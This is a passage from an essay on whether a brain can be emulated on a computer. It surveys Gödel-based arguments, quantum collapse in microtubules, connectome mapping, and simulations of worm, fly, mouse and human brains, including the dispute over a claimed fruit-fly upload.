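Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He works with soundness, a stronger property than consistency. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. He first concludes that mathematicians do not rely on any procedure they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this, but our reasoning could still follow a sound procedure that we cannot know to be sound.

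Penrose finds that possibility implausible. He argues that we could check the axioms one by one and would never rely on a rule of proof that we found dubious. Chalmers replies that a simulated brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any program that produces theorems into that form, but the resulting "rules" might be as complicated as the brain itself.

The second argument avoids this problem because nobody has to inspect F. In outline, it runs:

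1. Suppose that F captures all the mathematical reasoning that I could accept beyond doubt. Call this supposition "I am F".
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
3. I can therefore see, on this supposition, that G(F′) is true.
4. F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But F′ was meant to include everything I can see on this supposition, so I am not F.

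Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument and thought it deserved more attention than it had received. He eventually traced the problem to the claim "I know that my reasoning is sound". He adapted a result of the logician Martin Löb to show that certainty about one's own consistency leads to contradiction even for a reasoner that is not a computer. Suppose a sentence S means "I do not believe S". If I believed S, I would also believe that I believed it, and so I would believe a contradiction. I am certain that I never believe contradictions, so I conclude that I do not believe S. Since that is what S means, I now believe S, which contradicts my conclusion.

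Penrose (1996) answered that the certainty he meant covers only statements of the form "this computation never halts". Chalmers's sentence S is not of that form, so the paradox does not arise. Penrose gave the example of an imaginary reasoner that correctly answers every question about halting and can consistently trust all its answers.

The example works because the reasoner is not computable. The restriction does not help a computable reasoner, because "F is consistent" itself means that a search for a contradiction in F never halts. Penrose's argument therefore leaves a choice between denying that mathematicians are computable and denying that they can be certain beyond all doubt of their own soundness. The second is much easier to accept, because mathematicians can have excellent reasons to trust their methods and still be wrong. Lucas himself mentions that the early, intuitive form of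 set theory turned out to be inconsistent.

Another difficulty is that mathematicians make mistakes. Putnam notes that a program simulating a mathematician who sometimes withdraws a proof would have to be able to revise its answers, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs of that kind. For example, a program could start by answering that any program it is given will run for ever, then change its answer if that program stops. Each of its answers would eventually be right. Turing proved that no program can answer all these questions correctly without revising any answers, but this one eventually gets them all right because it never has to mark an answer as final.

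Lucas argued that self-correcting machines gain nothing, because Gödel's method also applies to the rule by which they add and drop axioms. But in a footnote he requires that the added axioms be "recursively enumerable", which means some program could list them all. The answers the guessing program finally keeps do not meet this condition, even though the program could run on an ordinary computer.

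Penrose also says he is not concerned with which arguments a mathematician could follow in practice. An emulation would have to match an actual mathematician, who produces a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and for any finite list of theorems there is a program that prints it. The Gödel argument therefore gives no example of something an emulated mathematician would get wrong. Feferman considers a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he writes that Penrose's argument does nothing to support his doubt.

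### Quantum collapse in microtubules

If Penrose is nevertheless right, something physical in the brain must be non-computable. He looks for it in quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states such as "here" and "there". A measurement finds only one of them, with a probability given by the theory. Physicists disagree about whether the superposition really collapses to a single state and, if so, what causes the collapse.

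Penrose thinks that gravity causes it. In general relativity mass curves space and time, so an object in a superposition of two positions would put spacetime into a superposition of two shapes. He proposes that this is unstable and lasts for roughly

*T* ≈ *ħ*/*E*

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A larger difference leads to a faster collapse.

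He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed a theory of how this might happen in neurons, called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Microtubules are hollow protein tubes about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their building block, tubulin, can switch between shapes. According to Orch OR, many tubulins enter a joint superposition of shapes and perform a quantum computation until gravity makes the superposition collapse, which brings about a moment of consciousness. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński calculate that a superposition of a billion tubulins would collapse after about half a second. If a tenth of each neuron's tubulin took part, those billion tubulins would be spread over roughly a thousand neurons.

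A collapse with a random outcome would not be an obstacle to emulation. Penrose proposes that some non-computable law determines which of the superposed arrangements remains, and that this could change the strengths of many synapses at once. He calls his reasons for expecting such a law "admittedly far from conclusive". He also mentions a very similar theory of collapse by other physicists in which the outcome is purely random.

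Unless they involve a non-computable law, quantum effects in microtubules would only increase the computation that emulation requires, though perhaps enormously. A classical computer simulating a billion tubulins with two shapes each could need 2 to the power of a billion numbers, a figure with about 300 million digits, but the calculation would still be computable.

### How long a superposition could last

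Orch OR also requires superpositions to survive until gravity can collapse them. When a molecule bounces off an object that is in two places at once, the molecule's later path depends on where the object was. The superposition then spreads into the surroundings, and the object on its own behaves as if it were in one place or the other. This process, called decoherence, happens very fast in a brain because the brain is warm and wet.

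The physicist Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly superpositions in the brain would break down. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have all these ions on both sides. A single collision is enough to reveal an ion's position and end the superposition, and with a million ions the first collision comes after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even a superposition of one ion would last only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. For microtubules, he considered a kink in the pattern of electric charge that travels along the tube, and found that a superposition of two kink positions would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Brain processes take a thousandth of a second or longer.

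Hagan and colleagues accepted that neurons do not stay in superpositions of firing and not firing, but objected that Orch OR involves no travelling kinks. Tegmark had assumed that the superposed states were at least 24 nanometres apart, while in Orch OR the distance is about the size of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times smaller. The lifetime in Tegmark's formula is inversely proportional to this distance, so the change accounts for most of the difference between his estimate and theirs. They also proposed that a gel of the protein actin, with ordered water around it, shields bundles of microtubules, which would lengthen the lifetime further.

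| Superposition | Who estimated it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ s |
| Kink in a microtubule | Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ s |
| Tubulin in two shapes | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s |
| Bundle of microtubules shielded by gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s |
| Time for gravity to collapse a billion tubulins | Hagan and colleagues | 0.5 s |

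Their criticism of the kink model is fair, but their own estimates may be too high. They use the electrical properties of a single tubulin, but the half-second collapse time is for a billion of them. Superpositions usually become more fragile as more parts join them, so Tegmark divides his lifetimes by the number of ions. If the same rule held for tubulin, even the longest estimate, a tenth of a second, would shrink to 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 comparison of the two sides, gives 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for microtubules, depending on how they interact with their surroundings.

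Hagan and colleagues also note that Tegmark's formula gives shorter lifetimes at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experiments show. The formula depends on temperature because Tegmark cautiously assumed that the nearby ion has the smallest uncertainty in position that quantum mechanics allows at a given temperature. This assumption makes the estimated lifetime longer, so the formula could fail near absolute zero without exaggerating how fast decoherence is in a living brain.

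### Microtubules and anaesthesia

Supporters of Orch OR have recently looked for evidence in anaesthesia, which removes consciousness while much of the brain's other activity continues. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, a sympathetic paper from 2025, points out that anaesthetics are generally more potent the better they dissolve in oil. Tubulin has oily pockets where anaesthetics might bind, and decades of work on other targets, such as ion channels, have not fully explained how the drugs work.

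In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether microtubules affect how quickly an anaesthetic causes unconsciousness. They injected male rats with epothilone B, a drug that enters the brain and stabilises microtubules, then gave them 4 per cent isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas. They timed how long it took before a rat placed on its back no longer turned over, which is a standard sign of unconsciousness. According to *Conscious active inference II*, a later paper from the same laboratory, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average than before they had the drug, which is a large effect. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review from 2026, reports that another group has broadly replicated and extended the finding, and *Conscious active inference II* describes a confirmation in mice.

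These results support the idea that microtubules play some part in isoflurane anaesthesia. But neurons use microtubules to transport materials and maintain their structure, so a drug that stabilises them could affect anaesthesia in classical ways. The drug might also change how quickly an animal breathes in the gas.

Other researchers have studied energy transfer within microtubules in solution. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning of the brain*, a 2026 paper that favours a quantum account, describes an experiment in which light energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres through the protein. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively. This is more direct evidence that anaesthetics affect the physics of tubulin, but even without them the energy travelled less than the length of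 a single tubulin unit, about 8 nanometres, and Orch OR needs a joint superposition of a vast number of units.

*Quantum theories of consciousness* proposes a more demanding test. Researchers would measure quantum signals in microtubules under many anaesthetics at different doses, and check whether the anaesthetics that weaken the signals most are also the most potent in animals and people. So far only computer models have shown such a correlation. Even a positive result would not settle whether the brain can be emulated in principle, because a quantum process that anaesthetics disrupt could still be computable. Showing that it isn't would require evidence of a non-computable law of collapse, and none of these experiments tests for one.

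### Exact real numbers

Siegelmann's neural networks, whose connection strengths are exact real numbers, offer a route to hypercomputation that needs no new theory of gravity. Suppose one strength is written in binary, and its *n*th digit after the point is 1 if the *n*th computer program eventually halts and 0 if it does not. If the strength begins 0.1011, the network can read off the answers 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on by doubling the number, checking whether the result is at least 1, removing the whole-number part and repeating.

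Every doubling also doubles any error. Reading the hundredth digit therefore requires the original strength to be accurate to about one part in 10³⁰, and answering questions about all programs requires unlimited accuracy. A neuron's voltage can't be that precise. It varies over about 100 millivolts, and each ion changes it by 1.6 billionths of a volt, so even without noise it has only about 60 million possible levels, enough for about 26 binary digits. Combining many neurons would give more digits, but still a finite number, which a computer could also store.

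Even a perfectly precise synapse would need the right digits. No program could calculate them, and random digits would not answer the questions. Hagan and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea of a non-computable mind, but they also reject this route for synaptic chemistry, because neurons release their chemical signals in discrete packets.

Some theorists have imagined machines that complete infinitely many steps in a finite time by doing each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step took a second, after fifty halvings a step would take less than 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, far less than an ion channel needs to open.

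It would also be hard to recognise a hypercomputer from its answers alone. Observers see only a finite number of answers, and some ordinary program could have produced the same ones. They would need a well-tested physical theory to justify the claim that no program could match every answer the device would give.

### Living organisation

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen attributed non-computability to the way organisms are organised rather than to unusual physics. In *Life Itself* (1991) he argued that an organism differs from a machine because it produces the things that produce it. A cell's enzymes, for example, drive the reactions that make its parts, including the enzymes themselves. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation" and claimed that any full model of it contains a circularity that no algorithm can capture.

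Causal loops are not hard to simulate, however. Imagine three enzymes, A, B and C. Each second, A makes new B equal to a tenth of A's amount, B makes C in the same way, and C makes A, while a tenth of each enzyme breaks down. A program can calculate the next amounts from the current ones, and if it starts with three units of A and no B or C, the amounts will settle at one unit each. The loop is circular only if we ignore time, because each new amount depends on the amounts a moment earlier. Real cells are far more complicated, and Rosen's claim concerns how they are organised rather than just the amounts of their parts. But in 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed his closure condition itself in the lambda calculus, a mathematical language equivalent in power to Turing machines.

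The simulated enzymes do not build or repair the computer, so the simulation lacks the self-production that Rosen thought essential to life. That may matter to whether the simulation is alive, but it does not show that the program will calculate the amounts wrongly. Similarly, astronomers can compute where a planet will be even though the planet does not run an algorithm to find its orbit.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make a newer argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. The world does not come divided into well-defined problems, so before an animal can apply any rule, it has to pick out what matters to it from an unlimited number of things it could attend to. They argue that no algorithm can fully capture this ability, and that cognition is therefore fundamentally not computational.

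This is a serious objection to any attempt to write down the rules of thought, since a programmer would have to decide in advance what could count as relevant. An emulation's rules would instead describe ion channels and synapses, which don't contain a list of relevant things in a real brain either. If an animal's sense of relevance results from what its cells do in its body and surroundings, then a sufficiently accurate emulation of all of these should behave as if it had the same sense. To refute this, Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that no computation can accurately approximate some physical process in the organism. That is a claim about physics and needs its own evidence.

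Their point that organisms keep remaking themselves does rule out a crude emulation, in which the set of parts is fixed and only their values change. Neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones throughout life, so the program would have to add and remove parts as it ran, which ordinary software does all the time.

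## How much biology a copy needs, and what digital animals have shown

Even if a brain is computable, anyone emulating one has to decide how much biological detail to include. In their 2008 report, Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics. In an informal poll at their workshop, most participants expected emulation to need something between level 4, where each neuron is a simple unit that fires spikes, and level 6, which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. A couple thought it might require modeling protein complexes, at least at first. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered the question open and thought that only experiments could answer it.

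### From a living brain to a running model

An emulation project has four stages. Researchers record the brain's activity while the animal is alive, map the brain's structure after the animal dies, fit a model to both sets of data, and connect the model to a real or virtual body.

Researchers recording neural activity have to choose between speed and coverage. Calcium imaging uses genetically altered animals whose neurons glow when active. A microscope can follow up to a million of these neurons at once, but it often takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, and a spike lasts about a millisecond. Electrodes detect individual spikes but record from a few thousand neurons at most. A newer method, voltage imaging, has followed between a quarter and a third of the neurons in a larval zebrafish at more than 200 pictures a second, though the team presented data from only one fish. Zanichelli and colleagues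 found that nobody had simultaneously recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons.

To map the wiring, researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Correcting one connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain took 33 person-years. The table shows how far recording and mapping had come by September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

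| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Map of the synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About half | About ten, from different worms |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80 per cent, roughly once a second | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, but without separating every cell | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord |
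| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 with one probe | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain |

Mapping will probably scale up further than recording. Researchers can spend years imaging dead tissue, but living tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer millimetre or so of a mouse's brain. The main obstacle to mapping is cost. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay whose author also co-wrote the 2025 report, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. The essay argues that new methods have brought the total down to about $100 million over five years. These methods swell the tissue so that its synapses are visible under ordinary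 light microscopes, give each neuron its own colour, and automate most of the proofreading. Nobody has yet used them together on a whole mouse brain, so the lower figure is a projection. At current speeds, just imaging a human brain would take some 30,000 electron microscopes ten years.

Researchers may therefore one day have a complete map of a mouse's or a person's brain but recordings from only a small part of it. They would have to infer how most of the neurons behave from their structure. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first working out how structure relates to activity in worms, fish and flies, because researchers can measure both in the same small animal.

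In the fitting stage, modellers choose equations for the neurons and synapses and adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches the recordings. They then test the model on data they held back. The test is harder when the model controls a body, because each movement changes the model's next sensory input, and an error in one step can lead to situations the recordings never covered.

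### What a map of the wiring leaves out

An electron microscope shows the shapes of neurons and where they touch. It shows very little about the molecules that determine what happens at each contact, such as the receptors on the receiving cell, or about the ion channels that make one neuron fire steadily and another in bursts. Modellers often estimate a connection's strength from the number or size of its synapses. They also sort neurons into types, measure a few cells of each type, and assume the rest behave the same way.

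Other signals bypass ordinary synapses. Some neurons pass current directly to each other through pores called gap junctions, which existing maps often record incompletely. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small chains of amino acids that can drift to cells the neuron has no synapse with. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons in worms and measured how other neurons responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some travelled outside the synapses.

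In humans, for example, about 100 micrograms of LSD can change how a person perceives the world for hours, although nearly all of the brain's wiring stays the same. A connectome would not show whether the person had taken the drug, or whether she was hungry, frightened or half asleep.

The role of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, is less clear. They supply neurons with nutrients and clear away used neurotransmitters. In mice, glial cells called astrocytes also change their activity together with neurons when the animal recalls a frightening experience. An emulation might be able to replace these functions with a few simple rules, or it might have to include the cells themselves.

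The need for plasticity, the processes by which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear, is easier to judge. Without it, an emulation might remember the original's childhood but could not form lasting memories of its own, much like a patient with severe amnesia.

Zanichelli and colleagues combine these ingredients into criteria for a "minimal brain emulation":

| Feature | What a minimal emulation needs |
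|---|---|
| Wiring | A complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Neurons included | Roughly those of the whole body |
| Cell types | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
| Model of each neuron | Several compartments, each with its own voltage |
| Neuromodulation | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | Microseconds or finer |

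A model that meets all of these criteria is only a candidate emulation and could still be inaccurate. When the same researchers rated existing models of all five animals, none scored highly on every feature, and some features did not appear in any model. The criteria are also a matter of judgement, because nobody has built an emulation that meets them and then removed one feature at a time to see which are necessary.

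### Why the same wiring can behave in different ways

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-digit number, it returned another number within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for an untried number. Trying every number, at two seconds each, would take about 600 million years. His point was that even simple rules can be practically impossible to work out from behaviour, and a person's brain is vastly more complicated than his program.

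Scanning changes the problem, because the investigator can look inside the machine. Someone who could read the Manchester computer's storage could copy the program without understanding it. But a connectome is more like a circuit diagram with many component values missing than a full copy of the storage.

Suppose a group of neurons excites itself, so that its activity is multiplied by *k* at each step. The map shows that the loop exists, but *k* depends on how strong the synapses are and how readily the cells fire, which the map shows poorly. If *k* is 0.9, the activity falls to 12 per cent of its starting level after 20 steps. If *k* is 1.1, it grows almost sevenfold. If *k* is exactly 1, the activity stays constant and the loop can store a number. Fish and people are thought to use circuits of roughly this kind to hold their eyes still after a glance. A 10 per cent error in how readily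 the cells fire would make the stored number fade or grow out of control.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the problem in larger networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They built an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for a brain and a "student" with the same connection strengths but different properties in its individual neurons, then trained the student to match the teacher. The shared wiring often did little to narrow down the student's activity, so the two networks could do the same task in different ways internally. But when the researchers also trained the student on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the remaining neurons usually matched too. The number of recordings needed depended mainly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, not on how many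 neurons it had.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to emulate a large brain from a full map and a few recordings. However, the student had the right equations and the exact strength of every connection, and a modeller working from a real connectome has neither.

Models of real brains show the same difficulty. In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, published a model of part of the mouse's visual cortex, which they had adjusted until its neurons fired at realistic rates. A follow-up study in 2023 found that the model didn't reproduce the pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex until the researchers changed its connection strengths and added feedback from other brain areas. The original settings were only one of many that could produce realistic firing rates.

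The best remedy is to interfere with the brain and see what changes. Testing how every neuron in a fly's brain affects every other would involve about 20 billion pairs. But only about 0.01 per cent of pairs share a synapse, and if neurons without a shared synapse have no direct effect on each other, only about 2 million pairs need testing. The worm experiments give some reason to doubt this assumption. Even so, such experiments can rule out models that passive recordings cannot, because two models that predict the same activity in a healthy brain may predict different effects from silencing a particular neuron.

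### Whether a preserved brain still holds its memories

A scan of a dead brain captures its structure but not its activity, so it can preserve a person's memories only if they are stored in the structure. There is good evidence that long-term memories do not depend on continuous activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the electrical activity in their brains stops, and patients who recover generally still know who they are and remember their earlier lives. The tissue must hold this information while the neurons are silent, but not necessarily in a form visible under a microscope. It might be held partly in chemical changes to proteins that the scanning process destroys or fails to detect.

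Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories are kept mainly in the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of the synapses. Respondents disagreed about which features mattered and at what scale. The median estimate was about 40 per cent for the chance that someone could extract any long-term memory from a static snapshot of a brain, and about the same for the chance that a preserved brain could in theory provide enough information for a successful emulation.

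Someone can believe that synapses store memories and still doubt that anyone could read them from a snapshot, since a scan may miss part of what makes a synapse strong. The survey shows that neuroscientists do not consider the idea absurd, but no experiment has tested their estimates by recovering a specific memory from a preserved brain. The median dates respondents gave for emulation were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans.

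### Worms and fish

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, is the obvious place to start because it has only 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986 after some 15 years of work. They pieced it together from several worms, so it does not describe any single worm. Later maps have shown that worms with the same genes can differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections. Nobody knows how much of this variation affects behaviour.

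Forty years after the first map, nobody has emulated the worm. Many of its neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched around 2011, built a detailed virtual body and models of the neurons. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version the project described in 2018, the nervous system drove the body without receiving sensory feedback.

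BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does include this feedback. It models 136 of the neurons in fine detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The virtual worm zigzags along a chemical gradient, similar to a real worm. When the researchers removed synapses or gap junctions from the model, it moved forward less well.

This is a substantial result, because the movement depends on the simulated neurons and their connections. But the model leaves out more than half of the nervous system and reproduces only this one behaviour. The researchers checked only five of the neurons against direct electrical measurements and based the others on similar cells. They also used a program to set the properties of the synapses so that the network's activity would resemble recordings. As *k* in the loop illustrates, different synapse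 properties might have produced the same zigzag.

Other researchers skip the biology and train an artificial network to predict the worm's neural activity. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, based on how the errors shrank with more data. By the definitions used here, such a network is a simulation. It can be useful without containing anything that corresponds to an ion channel or a synapse.

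A study of larval zebrafish gives clearer evidence that wiring can help predict neural activity. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in part of one fish's brainstem that helps to control its eyes. From this map they built a very simple model in which the number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection. Although the map came from one fish, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in recordings from 20 other fish. However, the model covers only about 2 per cent of the brain, and a reflex that every fish shares is easier to predict than anything a particular fish has learned.

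### The fruit fly

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built the most complete model of a fly's brain so far, using the connectome of an adult female. It includes more than 127,400 neurons, or about 91 per cent of the brain, which just meets the threshold for a "whole" brain. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, as in the earlier worked example. The researchers took the number of synapses between neurons from the connectome and used an earlier program's neurotransmitter predictions to decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits others.

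They had only one number left to fit, the strength of a single synapse, which they assumed was the same throughout the brain. They chose it so that when the neurons that taste sugar fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and tested its predictions in living flies. The predictions were right in 91 per cent of 164 cases, mostly about feeding and grooming. The model also correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons with a poorly understood role inhibits feeding.

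The model had only one adjustable number, so the researchers could not simply have fitted it to the answers, and most of its success must come from the wiring and the predicted neurotransmitters. The accuracy of 91 per cent is harder to interpret, because a model that always predicts "no effect" will also score well if most of the neurons in a test have no effect on the behaviour. Feeding and grooming also involve fairly direct paths from the senses to the muscles, where wiring is likely to matter most.

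The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas neurons in a living brain fire all the time. The model also has no gap junctions or plasticity, and it treats dopamine and similar neuromodulators as ordinary excitation. A virtual fly with this brain could not become hungry or learn to avoid a smell.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled a smaller part of the fly in a different way. Their network has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types from the visual system, arranged in repeating columns like those behind the fly's eye. They took the wiring from the connectome, but the properties of the cells and the strengths of the synapses were unknown. To set these, they trained the network to detect motion in film clips, assuming that a fly's visual system is good at this. They used no recordings of neural activity in the training, but the model's neurons came to respond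 much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. For example, the cells that detect movement in particular directions in a real fly also did so in the model.

Knowing what a circuit is for can therefore replace some of the missing measurements. The model did much worse when the researchers altered the wiring or swapped excitation for inhibition, which shows that its performance depended on the connectome. The method is less helpful when the task is harder to define than motion detection, as it is for a person's frontal cortex. The network also represents a typical fly, since the researchers built it by repeating a standard column, and training it on film clips would not restore anything an individual fly had learned.

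### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. It walked across sand towards slices of banana, stopped to groom itself, and ate, while points of light arranged in the shape of a fly's brain flickered beside it. A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The posts received millions of views. An upload is an emulation made from one particular brain and meant to carry on that individual's mind, so Andregg was claiming much more than that the company had built a good model.

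Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published on 10 March, explains how the system works. The team, which included Shiu, combined his model of about 140,000 simplified neurons with a virtual body that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly. The body has 87 joints and moves according to simulated physics. The two parts exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

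1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the connectome.
3. The program reads a few neurons that the team picked by hand, mostly "descending" neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body. It converts their activity into commands such as turn, walk, groom or eat.
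4. The body carries out the command for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which send signals to a nerve cord that helps coordinate the legs. The virtual fly has no model of this cord. Two kinds of descending neuron steer it, and another sets its speed. A controller that came with the virtual body moves the legs. It already imitated the walking of real flies, and the team changed it only slightly. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the movement. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

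Critics answered with a thought experiment in which a short script replaces the brain model: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise, walk forward. The video would look much the same, because the body's controllers already produce these movements. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, which supports research into brain emulation, argues similarly that the controllers could turn even random signals, or the output of a different animal's brain, into something that looks like a fly's behaviour. It also objects that the brain activity on display came from Lappalainen's visual model, while Shiu's model controlled the body. The company itself describes the visual activity as somewhat "decorative", since it had little influence on what the fly did.

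The thought experiment shows that viewers could not tell from the video how much the brain model contributed. The model may still have contributed something, since Shiu's model had already passed tests on real flies without any body. A better test would have been to run the same body with the connectome's connections shuffled. If the simulated fly had still found the banana and groomed itself at the right moments, the real wiring would not have been responsible. Eon's account includes no such comparison.

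The company's written account is far more cautious than its chief executive's post. It says that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and that exchanging information every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. It also says the results do not prove that structure alone can recover everything a fly does, and calls the system a platform for research and demonstration. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by arguing that uploading has different levels. But on that view, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, and so was any other model that used part of a real animal's wiring.

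Nobody has tested whether the virtual fly kept anything the original had learned. Its connectome came from one individual, but a single number sets the strength of all its synapses, and the controllers for its legs came from elsewhere. The Carboncopies Foundation proposes judging future attempts by whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is not performing a task. For an upload, it would also check whether the model reproduces the particular animal's memories or synaptic strengths.

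### Mice and people

Models of larger brains have grown quickly, mainly because computers have become more powerful. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, on the supercomputer Fugaku. According to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), it has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Each neuron is divided into hundreds of compartments. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the program tracks the flow of ions and the changes in voltage within them. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds.

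By the table's criteria, this model represents individual neurons in far more detail than Shiu's, but it has a much weaker connection to any real brain. The team took its data on cell types and connections from the Allen Institute's databases, which combine measurements from many mice. Since nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse cortex, the 26 billion connections cannot be copies of those in a particular animal. The model also lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still have gaps or be wrong about the brain. He thinks Fugaku could also hold a model of a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, but he was talking about whether the simulation would run, not whether it would behave like a monkey.

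The Blue Brain Project, which modelled part of a rat's cortex, shows how researchers fill in missing wiring. Its researchers placed 4.2 million virtual neurons of 60 shapes in a simulated block of tissue and connected them where their branches came close together. They then removed connections until the density of synapses matched measurements from real tissue. The resulting network had realistic statistics and spontaneous activity. But a brain's memories presumably depend on which neurons are connected, so a randomly generated network with the right averages would contain none of those memories.

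Smaller models can use more real data. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex. The model draws on a connectome from electron microscopy, measurements of individual synapses and cells, and large-scale recordings of spikes. It takes around ten hours to train on a single graphics processor. It is about 150 times smaller than the Fugaku model and still combines data from different animals, but recordings of activity constrain it much more directly.

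The largest simulation so far is from a team at Fudan University in China, which in 2024 simulated all 86 billion neurons in a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran roughly 65 to 120 times slower than a real brain. According to Asimov Press, the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain and gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The scan divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across, each containing nearly two million neurons on average. From it, the researchers could estimate how strongly one cube was connected to another, but not which neurons made the connections.

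The team adjusted this model until its activity resembled brain scans of a person looking at pictures. The correlation between the simulated and real signals was 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input. These scans measure changes in blood oxygen averaged over vast numbers of neurons, so a very different pattern of spikes could have matched them equally well. The simulation shows that a computer can run a network with as many units as a human brain has neurons, but hardly any of the network's trillions of connections are based on measurements of individual neurons.

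## Whether a copy that behaves the same would have experiences

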